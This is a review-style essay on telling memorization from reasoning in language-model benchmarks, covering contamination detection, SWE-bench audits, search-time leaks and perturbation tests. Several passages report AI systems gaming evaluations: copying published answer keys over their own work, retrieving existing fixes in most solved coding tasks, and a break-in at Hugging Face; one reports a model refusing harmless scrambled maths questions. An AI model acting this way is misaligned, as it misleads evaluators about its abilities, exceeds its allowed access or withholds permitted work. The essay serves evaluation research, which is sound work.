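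The resulting profiles separated knowledge from reasoning to some extent. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Scores for logical and quantitative reasoning were higher in models trained to write out a chain of thought before answering, including fairly small ones trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. As in the parallel with human ageing, a small model with reasoning training and a large one without it differ in their mix of abilities as well as in their total scores. The newest of the 15 models date from around the beginning of 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison still shows the kind of variation an analyst needs.

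The ratings also helped predict which questions a model would get right. On benchmarks outside its training data, a predictor that used the ratings reached an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.69 for a language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions.

The scales have two weaknesses for detecting recall. First, Zhou and colleagues estimate reasoning ability at level 4 using only questions on which no other demand exceeds 4. A question that rates 4 for both reasoning and chemistry therefore counts toward both abilities, and a model that gains only in chemistry may appear to improve at reasoning too. Second, a rating describes only the question, and a model that has memorized the solution to a level 4 puzzle can answer it without reasoning.

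Zhou and colleagues account for possible recall with an atypicality scale, which rates how unlikely a question is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in other tests. But GPT-4o assigns the rating by judging the question, without searching any model's training data. Atypicality also correlates highly with other demands, so unusual questions tend to be hard. When a model fails one, the analyst cannot easily tell whether it lacked a stored answer or the ability to work one out.

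### When knowledge and reasoning rise together

All these methods depend on variation, and they fail when knowledge and reasoning vary together. The table gives invented abilities for four models and their scores on two tests. On test A, knowledge contributes 80% of the score and reasoning 20%. On test B, the weights are reversed.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
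| Small | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Large | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Large, weak at reasoning | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

With only the first three models, the two tests give identical results. No factor analysis could recover the weights, because any mixture of knowledge and reasoning would produce the same numbers. Adding more models of the same kind, or more questions with the same two mixtures, would not help. Adding the fourth model shows that the tests differ, because it scores much higher on test A than on test B.

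In practice, scores are noisy and abilities are rarely perfectly correlated, so a large enough dataset may partly separate the abilities. But a new model usually has more training data, better reasoning training and more exposure to published tests than the one before, so a higher score on a troubleshooting test could come from any of these.

An assessor can create some of the missing variation. Bean and colleagues suggest that when a task requires background knowledge it does not aim to measure, evaluators should test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores. Suppose a model knows the relevant facts for 90 of the 100 troubleshooting questions and solves 72 of those 90. Missing facts cannot explain the 18 failures, so they point to weak reasoning or difficulty with the form of the question. The 72 successes are still ambiguous, because the model may have worked out each diagnosis from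 the facts or recalled it.

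## Finding out whether a model has seen the test

When a model answers a question correctly, it helps to know whether the question was in its training data. How an assessor can find out depends on what they have access to. A developer can search the training data. An outsider may see the probabilities the model assigns to a piece of text, or only its answers. Researchers have devised methods for each situation, but none can prove that a model has not seen a test.

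### Searching for the text

The most direct method is to look for the test in the training data. A program cuts each question into *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, and searches the training data for them. It flags a question as suspect if enough of its *n*-grams turn up. Developers run the same search before training to remove pages that overlap with well-known benchmarks.

The question "Which day of the week comes 100 days after a Tuesday?" has 11 words and therefore four 8-grams. A web page that quotes the question contains all four, but a page that asks "If today is Tuesday, what day will it be in 100 days?" contains none. Neither does a Spanish translation, although a model could learn the answer from either. Shorter *n*-grams catch more paraphrases but also flag unrelated pages that share common phrases. Some developers therefore compare embeddings, lists of numbers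 that represent a text's meaning, but then they have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match, and a textbook passage on the same topic is also close in meaning.

Overlap can also raise false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark built on Wikipedia passages. A search will find those passages in any training data that includes Wikipedia, even if none of the questions leaked. Oren and colleagues also point out that a developer's filter may have bugs or cover only some benchmarks.

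Outsiders cannot search a closed model's training data, because the developer keeps it secret. Many developers who publish their models' weights also keep the data secret. An outsider can search the public web instead, which shows whether a developer could have collected the question, but not whether it did or whether its filters removed the page.

### Marker strings

Benchmark creators can make their files easier to find in training data by putting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can then exclude any document that contains it. Testers can also use the string to check a trained model. Nobody could guess the string, so a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. However, that document may have discussed the benchmark without including any questions.

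The method works only if everyone who copies the benchmark keeps the string and every developer filters for it. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found copies of two benchmarks from which third parties had removed the string. A model trained on such a copy would have seen the questions but not the string, so a model that fails to complete the string may still have seen the test.

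### Membership tests

Other methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of a text. Their logarithms add up to the log-likelihood of the whole text:

log *p*(text) = log *p*(token 1) + log *p*(token 2 | token 1) + …

Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training texts, so an unusually high log-likelihood suggests that the model was trained on the text. If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, their product is 0.009, and the log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of that product, −4.7. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the log-likelihood would be −0.4.

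A high log-likelihood suggests that a model has seen a test question, but a model may also give high probabilities to a formulaic question it has never seen. The investigator therefore needs a baseline, such as the log-likelihood of similar texts that were not in the training data. If the two sets of texts differ in style, the effect of style can be mistaken for evidence of exposure. Oren and colleagues call such methods heuristic because they don't guarantee a limit on false alarms. The methods also require token probabilities, which an ordinary chat interface does not show.

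### The order test

Oren and colleagues found a way to take the baseline from the benchmark itself. A public benchmark is usually a file that lists its questions in a particular order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not assign it a higher probability than any other order, but a model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which.

The investigator joins the questions into one text in their published order, obtains the model's log-likelihood for it, and then does the same for *m* random shuffles. If *k* of the shuffles score higher than the published order, the p-value is

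*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

The *p*-value is the chance that the published order would rank at least this high if the model had not seen the file. Suppose the published order has a log-likelihood of −500.2 and four shuffles have −503.1, −501.7, −499.8 and −502.4. Numbers closer to zero mean more probable, so the published order ranks second of five and *p* = 2/5 = 0.4, which is no evidence of exposure. If the investigator tries 19 shuffles and none is more probable than the published order, *p* = 1/20 = 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance.

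With four shuffles, *p* cannot fall below 1/5, however much more probability the model assigns to the published order. A p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 shuffles. To avoid running so many, Oren and colleagues divide the file into shards, or groups of neighbouring questions. For each shard, they subtract the average log-likelihood of the shuffled versions from that of the published version. A *t*-test then checks whether the differences are above zero on average. If five shards gave differences of 2, 1, 3, 0 and 4, the mean would be 2 and its standard error about 0.71, so *t* = 2.83 and *p* is about 0.024. The test can detect even a small difference if it is consistent across shards.

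To validate the method, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters, mostly on Wikipedia text, and planted ten test sets in the training data. The sharded test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared ten times or more, with p-values below one in ten billion. In further runs, detection became reliable at about four copies.

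They also tested four openly available models, all now outdated. The clearest sign of exposure was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, which they considered borderline because they had run so many tests. A benchmark whose questions are numbered or grouped by topic can produce a false positive, so they advise creators to shuffle the questions before publishing them. The test will also miss exposure if the model was trained on the questions as paraphrases, in scattered pieces or in another order.

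### Asking the model to fill in the blanks

An investigator who can see only a model's answers can hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. In one version, the investigator shows a multiple-choice question, says which option is correct, hides one of the wrong options and asks for its text. There are many ways to write a wrong answer, so a model that reproduces the hidden option word for word may have seen the question before.

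Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used this method to test GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B on 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of 57 subjects. On average, the models reproduced the masked option exactly for 14.2% of questions and matched at least half of its words for 45.8%. In a second task, the models restored a word missing from the question itself 47.4% of the time. Reddy and Karmakar flagged a question if a model restored the missing word or matched at least half of the option's words, and on average they flagged 72.5% of questions.

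The reported figure is too high to accept as a rate of contamination. Reddy and Karmakar compared the results with random guessing, which almost never produces the right word, but any fluent reader can restore many missing words from the rest of the sentence. Wrong options can be predictable too. If three options read "both true", "both false" and "only the first is true", the fourth is obviously "only the second is true". A fairer baseline would be the models' success on similar questions that they could not have seen.

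DeepSeek-R1 never restored an option or a word exactly, yet it matched at least half the words of 76.6% of the masked options. Reddy and Karmakar infer that it had stored the gist of MMLU without the wording. But in another of their experiments, it answered only 29.2% of unaltered MMLU questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A fault in how their program read the model's output could explain all of these figures, and seems at least as likely as their inference.

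The audit had two other parts. For the first, Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for the opening of each of the 513 questions and checked excerpts from the top five results. They flagged a question if the excerpts contained more than 30% of its 8-grams and the exact text of the correct answer. They flagged 13.8% of the questions, ranging from 10.3% in the humanities to 18.1% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Philosophy had the highest rate of any subject at 66.7%, but that was only six of nine questions.

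In the other part of the study, GPT-4o reworded 100 different questions. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on paraphrases, and to 54.5% on versions that described key terms indirectly. On the indirect versions, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points in both law and ethics. The law and ethics figures are imprecise because each subject had only about 17 questions, and a faulty rewording would also lower the score. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases it had written.

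Reddy and Karmakar argue that the methods corroborate one another, because the web search and the masked options rank the four subject groups in the same order, with STEM first and the humanities last. But rewording lowered scores in ethics as much as in any other subject, and ethics is one of the humanities. Conventional wording could also explain the matching ranks, since it makes a question easier both to find online and to complete. The web search is reasonable evidence that many MMLU questions were available to developers, but the audit gives no reliable estimate of how many the models memorized.

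### From exposure to its effect on scores

Even a reliable list of leaked questions would not show how much seeing them raised a model's score. Measuring that would require comparing the model's score with the one it would have got without seeing them, and nobody can observe that second score.

Reddy and Karmakar estimate how much accuracy would fall without the contaminated questions by multiplying a typical accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by 0.4. For STEM subjects this gives 0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4 = 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points. But the factor of 0.4 is fixed in advance, so the result would be the same whether or not the models had gained anything from the leak.

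Comparing a model's results on flagged and unflagged questions is better, because it uses real answers. Suppose a model gets 18 of 20 flagged questions right and 60 of 80 unflagged ones, for a total of 78%. If it would have scored 75% on both groups without exposure, then exposure added three points to the total. But people may copy easy questions more often than hard ones, in which case the model would have done better on the flagged group anyway.

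A cleaner comparison tests models on new questions of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from AI. They called the new set GSM1k and matched it to the old one by number of steps and size of answers. People who saw one new problem among four old ones picked it out 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Two models released before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets. A large drop on the new problems was therefore a sign that a model had gained from familiarity with the old ones.

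The most affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap in almost every version, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or none. Even Phi-2, whose accuracy dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it was not relying on recall alone. Models that assigned GSM8K a higher log-likelihood also tended to have larger gaps (the squared rank correlation was 0.36), which suggests that leaked problems were part of the cause.

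The Mistral result also shows that a negative order test proves little. Oren and colleagues had found no sign that Mistral-7B assigned a higher log-likelihood to GSM8K in its published order (p = 0.507). Training on paraphrases of the test problems, or on many similar problems, could have raised the Mistral family's scores without producing that effect.

Exposure may also have little effect on a model that can solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation for leading models' small gaps, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. The comparison is now outdated because leading models were already scoring above 95% on GSM8K in mid-2024, which leaves no room to distinguish their successors. Zhang and colleagues also promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, and once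 a test set is published, new models are soon likely to be trained on it.

### How developers check their own scores

Developers can combine these methods with access to their own training data. The most detailed recent examples involve SWE-bench, a family of programming benchmarks. Each problem comes from an open-source project whose maintainers have already fixed a bug or added a feature. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the change, then writes its own code change, or patch. Hidden tests check whether the patch works. The maintainers' patch is public, so it may well be in the training data.

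In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that software engineers had reviewed. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is faulty marking. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

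The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns per problem to test what they remembered. All three reproduced the maintainers' patch or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the correct patches and might have revealed them, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for leaks. This is good evidence of exposure, but it does not show how many points exposure added to any model's score.

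The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the description omits, a model that remembers the original patch can pass where a competent programmer may fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included an unstated requirement recalled from the project's later release notes.

Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench Verified scores. In April 2026 it published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners. The model scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed overlapping material from the training data but still saw signs of memorization. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the original patch and reproduced its helper functions exactly.

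To check whether memorization explained the improvement, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the original and estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the tested model had memorized it. The auditing model looked for signs such as distinctive comments or identical code where other solutions were possible, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program searched for copied comments. If either method flagged any model's attempt at a problem, Anthropic recalculated every model's score without that problem.

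Anthropic repeated the calculation at every level of strictness. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement, but acknowledged that Mythos Preview had probably memorized some of the harder flagged problems that the older models failed to solve.

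The analysis supports the claim that Mythos Preview is better than its predecessors, but it is weaker evidence that 93.9% is a fair measure of the model's skill. An auditor that looks for copied text will miss a model that remembers the idea behind a patch and writes it differently. The score also looks suspiciously high given the flaws OpenAI found in about 82 of the 500 problems, which in its view made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems in all, so it must have passed at least 50 of the flawed ones. Either OpenAI overstated the flaws, or the model recalled or correctly guessed requirements that the descriptions omitted.

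Anthropic's checks on two other benchmarks show the difference between having seen a test and scoring higher because of it. Anthropic found the text of most of the questions and answers from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, in its training data. It then rewrote 100 items so that the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview scored higher on the new versions than on the originals, so the exposure apparently had little effect. For MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, Anthropic found many of the images in its training data but could not easily write equivalent questions, and it left the result out of the system card.

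OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified because it found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro. It withdrew the recommendation a few months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. By then, evaluators had also found that models could look up the answers.

### Finding the answers during the test

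Search-time contamination leaves a better record than contamination in training, because evaluators can log every page a model opens. Han and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, examined such logs for three search-based systems from Perplexity. They used three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions from many fields; GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; and SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers. They counted a question as contaminated if the system retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets.

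This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% in GPQA. In some cases the system noticed that the published answer differed from its own calculation and gave the published one anyway. On Humanity's Last Exam, one system was more than 10 percentage points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest, and another was more than 20 points more accurate.

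Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked access to Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, a full benchmark score would change by about half a percentage point at most. That is enough to reorder closely ranked models, but too little to make a model appear to have a capability it lacks.

The true rate may be higher, because the detector only recognised Hugging Face addresses that contained a benchmark's name and would have missed the same answers on a blog or in a paper. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, which suggests that later pages elsewhere on the web had helped. But they also found that search systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages.

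A page can also help a system without giving the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides leaks into three levels. At the mildest level, the search results reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. At the second, the system finds context about the question that narrows the search. At the most serious level, it finds the question and answer together and can simply copy the answer.

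Programming tests are much more exposed, because the solution may be in the project's later history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. In 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. Its scores dropped sharply when Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access. The testing firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 for the same reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 was a more extreme case of models looking for help outside the task.

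Evaluators can block known sources and check the logs for anything that got through. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had another model review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model had found it on such a site. Han and colleagues recommend using several such safeguards, because password protection on the original dataset doesn't block access to copies that other people have uploaded.

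Han and colleagues count a clue found online as contamination only if it derives from the test itself. When a dangerous-capability evaluation allows search, finding a relevant scientific paper is part of the ability it should measure, since a malicious user's model could find the same paper, but finding the answer key is not. Cutting off the internet prevents both, but also means testing the model with fewer resources than its users would have.

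## Changing familiar questions

If an assessor cannot find out whether a model has seen a question, they can change the question and see how this affects the answer. Researchers call such a change a perturbation. The method does not require access to training data or token probabilities, but it depends on the changed question being a fair match for the original.

### Two kinds of change

In an old puzzle, someone cuts one corner off a square with a straight cut, and the solver must say how many corners the shape has now. The answer is five, because the cut removes one corner and makes two.

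An assessor could change only the wording, so that a carpenter saws one corner off a square tabletop. The answer is still five, and a model that reasons should still give it, but a model that stored only the exact text of the puzzle may fail. The assessor could instead change the meaning, so that the carpenter saws a narrow strip off one whole side. The answer is then four. A model that reasons should get this right, but one that recognises the old puzzle and recites its solution will say five.

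The two changes work best together, because a model that has stored the gist of the puzzle will still answer correctly after the rewording, and one that ignores the cut altogether will get the strip question right by accident.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, made both kinds of change to school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They tested three open models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and kept only the problems that a model had solved at least once in ten attempts without writing any reasoning. These are the cases where recall and unwritten reasoning are hardest to tell apart. When one number in each problem was altered so that the answer should change, the models still gave the old answer to 27% to 32% of the English problems without written reasoning, and to 16% to 25% with it. They solved 70% to 86%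 of the English paraphrases without written reasoning and nearly all of them with it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized some answers but mostly recomputed them. The share of old answers probably overstates recall, since about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. But a model can avoid the old answer without finding the new one, and the published ratio doesn't show how often this happened. The paraphrase scores are hard to interpret because some of the original successes were lucky and would not have recurred even with identical wording.

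Changes that alter a question's meaning can produce much worse results. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 158 Chinese questions from RoR-Bench, a benchmark of subtly altered familiar problems. The models averaged 28%. One question asks how many corners a square has after someone removes a side. The expected answer is four, but models tended to say five. This looks like recall of the familiar puzzle about removing a corner, but "removing a side" could also mean erasing one of the four lines. A reader might also take the odd wording for a misprint and deliberately answer the familiar puzzle. Even when the prompt included the expected answer, the models averaged only 85%, which suggests that some of the questions are open to dispute.

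### Why many versions help

A single altered question may be in the training data, or the model may guess the answer. Evaluators therefore often turn a question into a template with slots for names, objects and numbers. A template with ten slots and ten options for each has ten billion versions. A training set is unlikely to contain more than a small fraction of them, so a model that answers randomly chosen versions correctly must have learned something more general than a list of answers.

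The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table, where its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. The machine would seem intelligent from the outside, although it only retrieves stored replies. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out a lookup table in principle. In practice, the table soon becomes impossibly large because each further exchange multiplies its size. The number of versions of a question matters for the same reason, since each further slot in a template multiplies that number by ten.

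However, the number of versions can make a test look harder to memorize than it is. If only three of the ten slots hold numbers that affect the answer, a model that ignores the names and objects needs just 1,000 stored answers. A model could also store the method ("multiply the first number by the second, then subtract the third") and apply it to all ten billion versions. Success on a template is good evidence that the model isn't relying on stored answers, but it shows only that the model can solve new instances of a known type.

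Even a large sample of questions can miss a model's errors, as Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. Suppose a model either answers all ten billion versions correctly or fails on one block of 2,001 neighbouring versions, and the tester doesn't know where the block would be. A tester who asks a million questions has at most a 1,000,000 × 2,001 / 10,000,000,000, or about 20%, chance of hitting it. Otherwise, the perfect model and the flawed one produce identical records.

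In its general form, the theorem concerns a test with 2ⁿ possible questions, where *n* is large. No method that asks *T* questions can be relied on, even two times in three, to estimate the number of errors to within *M* if

*T*(2*M* + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²

This holds even if the tester chooses each question based on earlier answers, and even if a fairly small circuit computes the model's answers.

Averages are much easier to estimate. A random sample of 1,000 versions gives the model's overall accuracy to within about three percentage points, and 2,001 errors in ten billion would hardly affect that accuracy. But if a model will work in *m* unrelated settings, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to *m*.

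Widespread errors are also easy to find. A model that recites one stored answer will be wrong on almost every version that needs a different one, so a few versions will expose it. The theorem is a bigger problem for broad claims of safety. It applies to successes as well as errors, so a model that fails every sampled question might still succeed on a small group that the test missed. A finite set of questions therefore cannot show that a model could never help with a type of hazardous task.

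### GSM-Symbolic and the problem of difficulty

The best-known template test is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues released in 2024. They took 100 problems from GSM8K and wrote 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, all now outdated, and accuracy was consistently lower on the new versions. They took this as a sign that language models lacked genuine reasoning. In a further experiment, adding one clause to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026).

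A drop in score on the new versions of questions is evidence of recall only if they are as easy as the originals. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found that the new versions were harder because they tended to contain larger numbers. A model may understand a problem and still make a mistake in a longer multiplication.

Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models and corrected the statistics. The 5,000 new problems are 50 versions each of 100 templates, and versions of the same template are not independent evidence. When the analysis let difficulty vary by template, the drop was statistically significant for eight models. It was no longer significant for four of those after adjusting for the size of the numbers. The drop also disappeared for one small model, Phi-2, when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic. Gemma-2-9B and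 Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they could find no explanation except patterns learned in training. The other models may still have relied on recall to some extent, since 100 templates are too few to detect a small effect.

### Disguising real languages

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes an unusually full set of checks on whether its altered questions are fair. It starts from 82 problems set by the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and apply them. A model that already knows the language can skip the reasoning and translate.

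To prevent this, they disguised the languages by consistently swapping letters and groups of letters. Random swaps would have ruined many of the problems. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz*, *-suz*, *-süz* or *-sız*, depending on the vowel before it, and a solver can find that rule only if the swaps keep related vowels grouped. Experts therefore wrote a separate set of permitted swaps for each problem. With up to six disguised versions per problem, the benchmark has 6,995 small questions, and only exact answers count.

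The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems. GPT-5 had the highest score on the disguised ones, at 0.48. Counting only the version of each question on which the model did worst lowered that score to 0.29.

The disguise might simply have made the problems harder. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still led to the solution. Khouja and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 172 people each attempted the original or disguised version of one of six easier problems. The disguise lowered people's scores by 5.7 percentage points. On the same six problems, the models' scores fell by 8.6 points on average, but the reasoning models' scores fell by only 5.8. Unfamiliar spelling could therefore explain the reasoning models' whole loss on easy problems. Over the full benchmark, the best score fell by about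 11 points, but the trial can't show how much the disguise would have lowered people's scores on the harder problems.

Other checks do suggest that the models used prior knowledge of the languages. GPT-4o answered 8% of the original questions correctly even without the information needed to work them out, but only 2% of the disguised ones. Among the harder problems, disguising the language lowered scores more when it had more speakers, and so probably more text in the training data. Average scores fell by nearly 0.6 on problems in Japanese, Finnish and Italian. If unfamiliar spelling were the only cause, scores should have fallen about equally for languages with many speakers and those with few.

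The team also obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before they appeared online. The models could not have memorized the solutions, yet disguising these problems lowered scores by a similar amount. The models were therefore using what they had learned about the languages in training rather than stored answers to the problems.

The check on tokens is less convincing. A disguised word may break into unhelpful tokens, so the team made one model, Aya-23-35B, read the text letter by letter. Its score on the disguised problems did not improve. But the model had solved under 9% of the original problems, so an improvement would have been hard to detect.

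### Old and new questions under the same changes

Changing a question can make it harder, so *ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same changes to older and newer questions. If the changes only add difficulty, scores should fall about equally on both groups, but if models have memorized the older questions, scores should fall more on those. The questions come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. The older group has 500 questions from 1983 to 2023, and the newer group has the 30 questions from 2024.

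AI agents rewrote each question in a new setting, and other agents checked the result. In one case, an equation about two numbers became the same equation about the growth rates of two plants. The agents also made three noisy versions of each question, with typing errors or irrelevant text. The altered score for a question is

½ (result in the new setting + worst result on the three noisy versions)

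Across 16 models, scores fell by an average of 24.9% on the older questions and 11.8% on those from 2024. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to leaked questions. They also point out that human contestants found the 2024 examination about as hard as earlier ones, but OpenAI's o1-preview got 74% of the older questions right and only 50% of the newer ones.

Part of the difference arises because the two averages cover different models. Four weak models solved none of the original 2024 questions, so they have no percentage drop for that year and count only in the average for older questions. For the other 12 models, the average drop is 19.8% on older questions and 11.8% on 2024 questions. That gap still suggests leakage, though the 2024 figure is imprecise because it is based on only 30 questions.

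Taking the worst of three results also lowers the score of a model that recalls nothing. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each version of a question, independently of the others. It solves all three noisy versions only 51% of the time, so its altered score is about 0.66 instead of 0.8. The drop in either group is therefore a poor measure of recall, and comparing the two groups is more useful. Three mathematics students confirmed that the altered 2024 questions kept their original answers.

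Disguising a familiar question can add a new task, such as guessing a code. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026), logically equivalent rewrites lowered average scores by 41% to 49%. Two computer science students had checked the equivalence. One rewrite replaces the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Venus and Mars are the second and fourth planets from the Sun, but Jupiter is the fifth and Saturn the sixth, so a solver who had to guess the code would probably get the answer wrong even if its logic was sound.

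Unfamiliar terms may lower a model's performance less than familiar words used in misleading ways. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports an experiment using the rules of 35 games, in which models had to work out the state of play after several moves. Replacing the terms in the rules lowered performance only mildly. Random strings of letters lowered it least and ordinary words lowered it most, perhaps because the words' usual meanings clashed with their roles in the game.

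### How newer models do

Leading models now handle changes to familiar questions much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* reuses the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Irrelevant context caused performance to collapse in GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, but not in the newer o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tried 13 drastic changes on AIME questions from 2024 and 2025. The changes included reversing the words, writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, and interleaving two problems letter by letter. The researchers confirmed with a program that each change was reversible, and for nearly all the changes they told the model how to undo it. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%.

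Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to process many of the scrambled questions. Golikov and colleagues suspect its safety filters misclassified these questions as attempts to get around its safeguards. Refusals can make scores on questions about hazardous subjects equally misleading.

GPT-5.4's result shows that the model does not depend on the usual layout of a question. The result is weaker evidence against recall, because the original question had long been public and a model could unscramble the text and then recall the answer.

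In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 percentage points, from about 91%. The paper attributes the drop to how misspelled words are split into tokens. If so, a change that preserves a question's meaning may sharply lower a model's accuracy even if the model hadn't memorized the question.

### When new questions are too much like the old ones

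An evaluator can test a model on questions held back from its training instead of altering familiar ones. Benchmarks have long had separate training and test splits for this purpose. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how much this separation still reveals about models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers.

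They trained some copies of a model on the training split and others directly on the test split, then gave both the test. The second group had in effect practised on the exam paper. Their measure is the share of its score that a model loses by not having done so:

gap = (score after training on the test − score after training on the training split) / score after training on the test

A model with 7 billion parameters scored 91.87% and 91.72% on GSM8K, a gap of 0.16%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 74.00% and 74.04%, so training on the test questions gave no advantage. The gap stayed small with another model family, another reinforcement learning method, and questions in medicine and logic.

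Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, produced a gap of 35% on MATH. But fine-tuning also made the model worse, which makes that contrast less informative. The model scored 68.8% with no extra training and 64.2% after fine-tuning, even when it was trained on the test itself.

A gap near zero could be good news, since a model that had learned a fully general method would also produce one. Chen and colleagues argue that the test cannot distinguish such a model from one that has merely adapted to this type of problem, because the two splits are so alike. In October 2025 they wrote that the traditional assumption about unseen questions "no longer holds for RL". In the 2026 version they say more cautiously that it may be insufficient.

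The researchers' argument depends on the results for problems that had been changed more. They trained a model on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems and tested it on progressively less similar sets. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 percentage points on the most similar set and lost 2.5 on the least similar. It is plausible that the gain shrinks as the problems become less similar, but each set had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two answers.

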